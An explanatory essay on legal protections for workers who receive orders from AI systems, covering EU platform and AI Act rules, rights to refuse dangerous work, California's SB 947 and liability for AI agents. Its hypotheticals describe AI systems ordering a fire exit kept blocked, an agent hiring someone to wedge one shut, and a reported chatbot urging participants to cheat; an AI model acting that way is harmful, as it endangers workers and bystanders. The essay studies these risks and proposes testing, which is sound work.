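The home-care agency can decide whether to give workers a nurse who can reverse the scheduling system's orders. European law has begun to require some companies to do something similar, and older safety laws let workers refuse tasks that could kill or seriously injure them. But most of the new rules did not yet apply in December 2026, and the older laws protect a refusal only under narrow conditions.

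### Platform workers in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organize people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about those people. Simet and Bacciarelli report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The practice has spread from food delivery to cleaning and care work, so a home-care agency that takes bookings through an app could count as a platform.

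Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This requirement addresses the common mistake of assuming that human operators have the authority to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, lists this among wrong assumptions about oversight. If the agency gave its nurse this role, she could reverse a dangerous route without risking her job.

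The worker who declines the route has different rights. She can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, discuss it with a contact person and request a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It may not punish her for complaining, and only a human may suspend or close her account.

Two weeks may be soon enough for a dispute over a suspended account, but it is too long when a client needs insulin before dinner. The directive gives the worker no explicit right to ignore an instruction while she waits. It also requires the platform to correct a decision only if it infringed her own rights, so the platform might not have to correct a route that endangers only her client.

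Platforms must also give workers a way to contact each other privately. Workers could use this to find out whether colleagues had refused the same instruction. Knowing that might help them refuse too, because seeing others refuse sharply reduced obedience in one of Milgram's experiments.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to pass national laws putting the directive into effect. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and a few already had laws that covered parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that France was still drafting its legislation. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) write in *Employees without Employers* that the upper house of Germany's parliament was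 still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn.

Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so a courier in Milan can use these rights before a courier in Berlin can. Researchers could compare how often platforms reverse automated decisions, and how often workers get hurt, in countries that adopted the rules early and late. The laws are too new for any such results.

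### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. Its high-risk category includes systems that employers use to hire or dismiss people, evaluate their performance, or assign tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. A program that gives the best shifts to workers with high ratings would probably count as high-risk, but one that only looks for the shortest route might not, even though a bad route can put workers in more danger than a bad shift.

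Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a system's output, and stop the system. Employers must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it.

Knowing that a system can be wrong may not help much by itself, since participants in the simulated drone strikes deferred to a robot that had told them it could be wrong. Practice with planted errors would probably do more good than an on-screen warning, which an employer might use to try to meet the requirement.

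None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment. The same amendment weakened a duty to train staff. Instead of ensuring that staff understand AI well enough, employers now have to take measures that support their learning.

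Systems already in use on the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private home-care agency that starts using a scheduling system in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the oversight duties. Replacing the system's underlying AI model could end the exemption if that counts as a significant change.

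### The right to refuse dangerous work

Workers had a limited right to refuse dangerous orders long before software began giving orders. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1981, protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The employer can't order them back while that danger continues. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, and the United States is not one of them.

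The best-known American case began at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio in 1974. A maintenance worker fell to his death through a wire screen high above the factory floor. Less than two weeks later, a foreman told two others to work on the screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that protects such refusals. It applies only if:

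- the worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative;
- a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury;
- the danger is too urgent to wait for the government's safety inspectors;
- the worker has asked the employer to fix the problem, where possible, and the employer has not done so.

An AI supervisor complicates the last condition, because a worker whose app has no query button may not know how to ask. It could also affect what a reasonable person would believe, since an employer could argue that a reasonable worker would have trusted a system that is right 99 percent of the time. A court should give that argument little weight if the worker could see the danger directly, because the system's average accuracy is weak evidence that a visibly broken screen is safe.

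The federal regulation and the convention cover only danger to the worker, so neither would protect the home-care worker who refuses a route because it endangers her client. A 1989 EU safety directive comes closer because it also covers danger to others. If employees face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and can't reach their superior, employers must let them take appropriate steps to avoid it. An employee who has an AI supervisor and no human to call is in much the same position, although lawmakers did not have AI supervisors in mind.

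### Two California bills

California's legislature passed bills on automated management systems in 2025 and 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7. He objected to its requirement that employers notify workers before using such systems, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). On September 30, 2026, he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

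Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a written notice that identifies a person to contact. The law also bars employers from using an automated system to violate safety laws, which is the closest it comes to limiting what a system may order.

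The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions, collected on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required the human reviewer to investigate independently and allowed workers to sue. The final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. If those data are wrong, the reviewer may repeat the system's mistake.

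The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $50. A court can also order the employer to stop. By comparison, platforms that break the EU directive's rules on automated management can be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

Seven of the nine AI bills that unions backed in California in 2026 became law, but Governor Newsom vetoed two that would have protected health care workers, Johnson reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). One of the bills he signed keeps licensed health workers, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions, according to Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). That law could help a nurse who disagrees with a system about treatment, but it is less likely to help an unlicensed home-care worker who disagrees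 with one about which route to take.

### An order to keep a blocked exit closed

Suppose someone has stacked pallets against a fire exit in a warehouse. A packer starts to clear them, and the AI system running the shift orders him to leave the door closed and go back to packing.

If he is an employee in the United States, his employer is already breaking the law, because federal rules require clear exit routes and exit doors that open from the inside. It makes no difference that software gave the order. He can complain to his manager or to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and his employer may not punish him for it. If it does, he has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint.

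His right to refuse the order is much less certain. There is no fire yet, so OSHA may have time to act, and the building may have other exits. He would have a strong case for refusing once he smelled smoke, but by then people would already need the exit. Federal law therefore protects him better if he reports the exit than if he refuses to go back to packing.

California gives him more protection. A state law older than both AI bills bars employers from firing someone for refusing work that would violate a safety rule and create a real and apparent hazard to them or their coworkers. The law applies even when there is time to call an inspector. According to a California Senate analysis, warehouses also may not enforce quotas that prevent workers from complying with safety law. If clearing the pallets made him miss his packing target, the employer could not lawfully punish him for that.

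The table shows how his position would change with his location and employment status.

| Who the packer is | What helps him | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US employee | Protection for reporting the exit | Refusing before a fire starts is legally risky |
| California employee, from July 2027 | A broader right to refuse, and SB 947's ban on using software to break safety law | He can't sue under SB 947 himself |
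| EU employee | Protection for leaving or acting in serious and imminent danger | The AI Act's oversight duties have not started |
| EU platform worker with employee status | A ban on automated systems that put his safety at risk | Most countries have not adopted the directive |
| Self-employed EU platform worker | Usually an explanation and a human review | The directive's safety rules don't cover him |
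| US contractor | Freedom to turn down the job | OSHA's retaliation rules and SB 947 cover employees |

The largest gap in these protections is for contractors. LegiScan's *CA SB7* shows that the vetoed bill covered independent contractors. Early versions of SB 947 did too, but the legislature removed contractors from the bill. A court may decide that a worker is an employee even if the company calls him a contractor. The EU directive makes this easier to establish by presuming that he is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls him. But he may still have to win a legal dispute about his status before he can use the protections, and he has to decide whether to follow an order when he receives it.

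A worker hired by an AI agent through an online marketplace may have even less legal protection. If the marketplace only displays listings and doesn't organize the work, it might not count as a platform under the EU directive. The agent can't be an employer because it is not a legal person. The worker can turn down the job and lose the fee, but may not know whom to report.

### Rules for the system itself

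Developers and marketplaces could also try to stop a harmful order before it reaches anyone. Krook describes how an AI agent follows instructions from its developer as well as its user. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and developers can add hidden instructions for a model to reject illegal requests. Usage policies also limit customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

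These rules work best when the harm is obvious from the request. A model might refuse to trap people in a burning building but tell a packer to keep door 4 closed, because nothing in the request identifies door 4 as a fire exit. An employer could prevent this by giving the system a list of fire exits and blocking any order to close or obstruct them. A fixed block would be more dependable than a general instruction to avoid harm, but it would cover only dangers someone has thought of.

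There is little evidence on how often developers' rules prevent AI systems from giving people harmful orders. The rules evidently did not stop a GPT-4o chatbot from telling participants in one experiment to cheat at a die-roll task. Cheating in a small experiment is minor, so this doesn't show that the same model would have told someone to obstruct a fire exit. Developers could test this by giving a model a simulated warehouse where the fastest plan depends on a blocked fire exit, and counting how often it tells a worker to leave the exit blocked. They should run the test with and without a label identifying the door as a fire exit, since a model can't apply a safety rule to a hazard that isn't in its input.

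The evidence on screening by marketplaces is slightly better. Mehta and Deshkumar's simple rules produced only one apparent false alarm on RentAHuman, so such rules can find suspicious listings without blocking many honest ones. But these listings were already public, so they had passed whatever checks the marketplace used. The study also can't show how many harmful listings the rules missed, and an order to wedge a door shut could easily pass as a small repair job.

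### Who answers for an AI agent's order

When an employer's own system orders a packer to leave an exit blocked, the employer is responsible for the exit. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent hires a stranger. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to stop thefts from a stockroom, and the agent pays someone $25 to wedge the back door shut. Neither the owner nor the worker knows that the door is the fire exit, and a customer later dies in a fire.

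Under criminal law's long-standing innocent agent principle, someone who tricks an unknowing person into committing a crime is guilty of it, and the unknowing person is not. Here the worker is the innocent agent, but the order came from software, which can't have criminal intent, and the owner didn't intend the harm either. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap.

The gap is smaller in this example than it first appears, because the owner already has a legal duty to keep the shop's exits usable. Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that the owner ordered anyone to block the door. The gap would be larger for a harm that no existing safety rule covers.

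Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, when the risk is common knowledge. Users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit a separate offense. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the AI system itself because it would be impractical.

The case for making users liable is fairly strong, since they choose what an agent may do and how much it can spend. Developers can test a model before release and change its safeguards, but strict liability would sometimes punish them for behavior they could not have predicted. Liability is hardest to justify for workers. The threat of prosecution might make them ask what an errand is for, but someone hired for $25 may not get an honest answer. Workers could also become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," taking the blame for a system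 they had little control over. A fairer rule would hold them liable only for ignoring an obvious warning at the scene, such as an exit sign above the door.

Investigators would also need a way to find the user, and RentAHuman's labels are too unreliable to help much. Any of these liability rules would be easier to enforce if lawmakers required marketplaces to verify the person behind each account and keep a record of the agent's instructions.
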